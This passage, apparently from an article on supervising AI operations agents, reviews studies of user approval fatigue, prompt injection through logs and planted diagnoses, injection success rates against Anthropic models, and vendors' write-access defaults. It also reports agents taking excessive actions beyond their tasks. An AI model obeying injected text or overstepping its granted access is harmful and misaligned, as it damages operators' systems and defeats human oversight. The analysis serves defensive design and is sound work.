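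Asking people to set rules beforehand does not necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. People who wrote their own rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved each action. They mostly chose "ask me" as the rule, then said yes when the agent asked. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

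*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

None of these studies put a plausible but wrong repair in front of an engineer on call. The results still suggest that an operator should not rely on approval alone, and should make requests rare and show the evidence behind them. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of single commands, so reviewing a whole repair may work better than reviewing each step. (People may also reject plans simply because they want something different.)

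The content of an approval request matters too. In a sample request from Microsoft's *Run modes*, a guide to Azure SRE Agent, the agent tells the engineer that a service is slow because of high memory use and proposes a restart, with buttons to approve or deny it. The engineer sees the agent's diagnosis but not the log lines behind it. If an attacker planted the diagnosis, she is judging the attacker's claim without seeing its source. Hossain and colleagues' version takes its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

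### The case against strict division

If the reader correctly reports a crashed service to an engineer at 2 a.m., the engineer may need half an hour to wake up, log in and restart it, which the agent could have done at once. For a shop losing sales every minute, that delay may cost more than an occasional needless restart. This is a good reason to automate restarts, but not to give the same agent access to DNS records.

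Newer models also resist many attacks without any division. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 injection attempts against Anthropic's models in August's automatic mode, and none succeeded. Without the automated check, 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded. If attacks almost never work, stopping them does not justify halving the number of completed tasks.

This argument is weaker for some types of attack than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without protection, but 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded on ReplanInject, where the agent had a legitimate reason to act on what it read. An operations agent always has such a reason. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its testers did poorly.

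### What vendors ship, and the pull towards write access

IANS Research advises companies to give agents that read logs and alerts read-only access, and to block them from DNS, identity systems, deployment tools and production. Jeff Brown, one of its advisers, warns that if the agent reading those logs also has write access to live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line". IANS also recommends giving each agent its own login, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

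AWS at first took much the same approach. Its DevOps Agent could open tickets but had no tools for changing a customer's resources, and AWS listed this among its safeguards against prompt injection. AWS added such tools on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026) found in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that they were off by default. An administrator has to create a role for the agent and turn the feature on, and a person has to approve every change. The agent then receives temporary credentials for that change only. Whatever the role permits, the agent can use only operations on AWS's list and refuses to delete resources.

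In Takayama's test, the agent diagnosed a missing firewall rule but could not restore it, because that operation was not on AWS's fixed list. It did repair a missing network route after he clicked "Approve". The list resembles the one in the nine-bit example, but here the agent that proposes the change has also read the logs. The person approving the change therefore has to catch any harmful change that the list allows.

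Azure SRE Agent also starts with read access, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, and cannot change anything until the customer grants it more access. Microsoft once promised that, by default, the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval. In an earlier version of *Run modes*, incident response plans asked for approval by default, and a global setting enforced this until an administrator changed it. In a later version, the default for these plans is "Autonomous", and the global setting applies only to plans without their own mode. Microsoft still recommends approval for production incidents, but if a customer grants write access and keeps the plan's default, the agent may act without it.

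Microsoft also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automating those that staff consistently approve. This is reasonable if staff check each proposal against the evidence. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. If a team approves almost everything, many repairs will soon seem safe to automate, whether or not anyone checked them.

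Sedai, which sells software for managing cloud systems, has a default mode that only analyses monitoring data. Yet its *Understanding Operation Modes* recommends granting read-write access during setup, so that customers can try the more autonomous modes later without delay. A customer who follows this advice but stays in the default mode has given write access to a product it uses only for reading.
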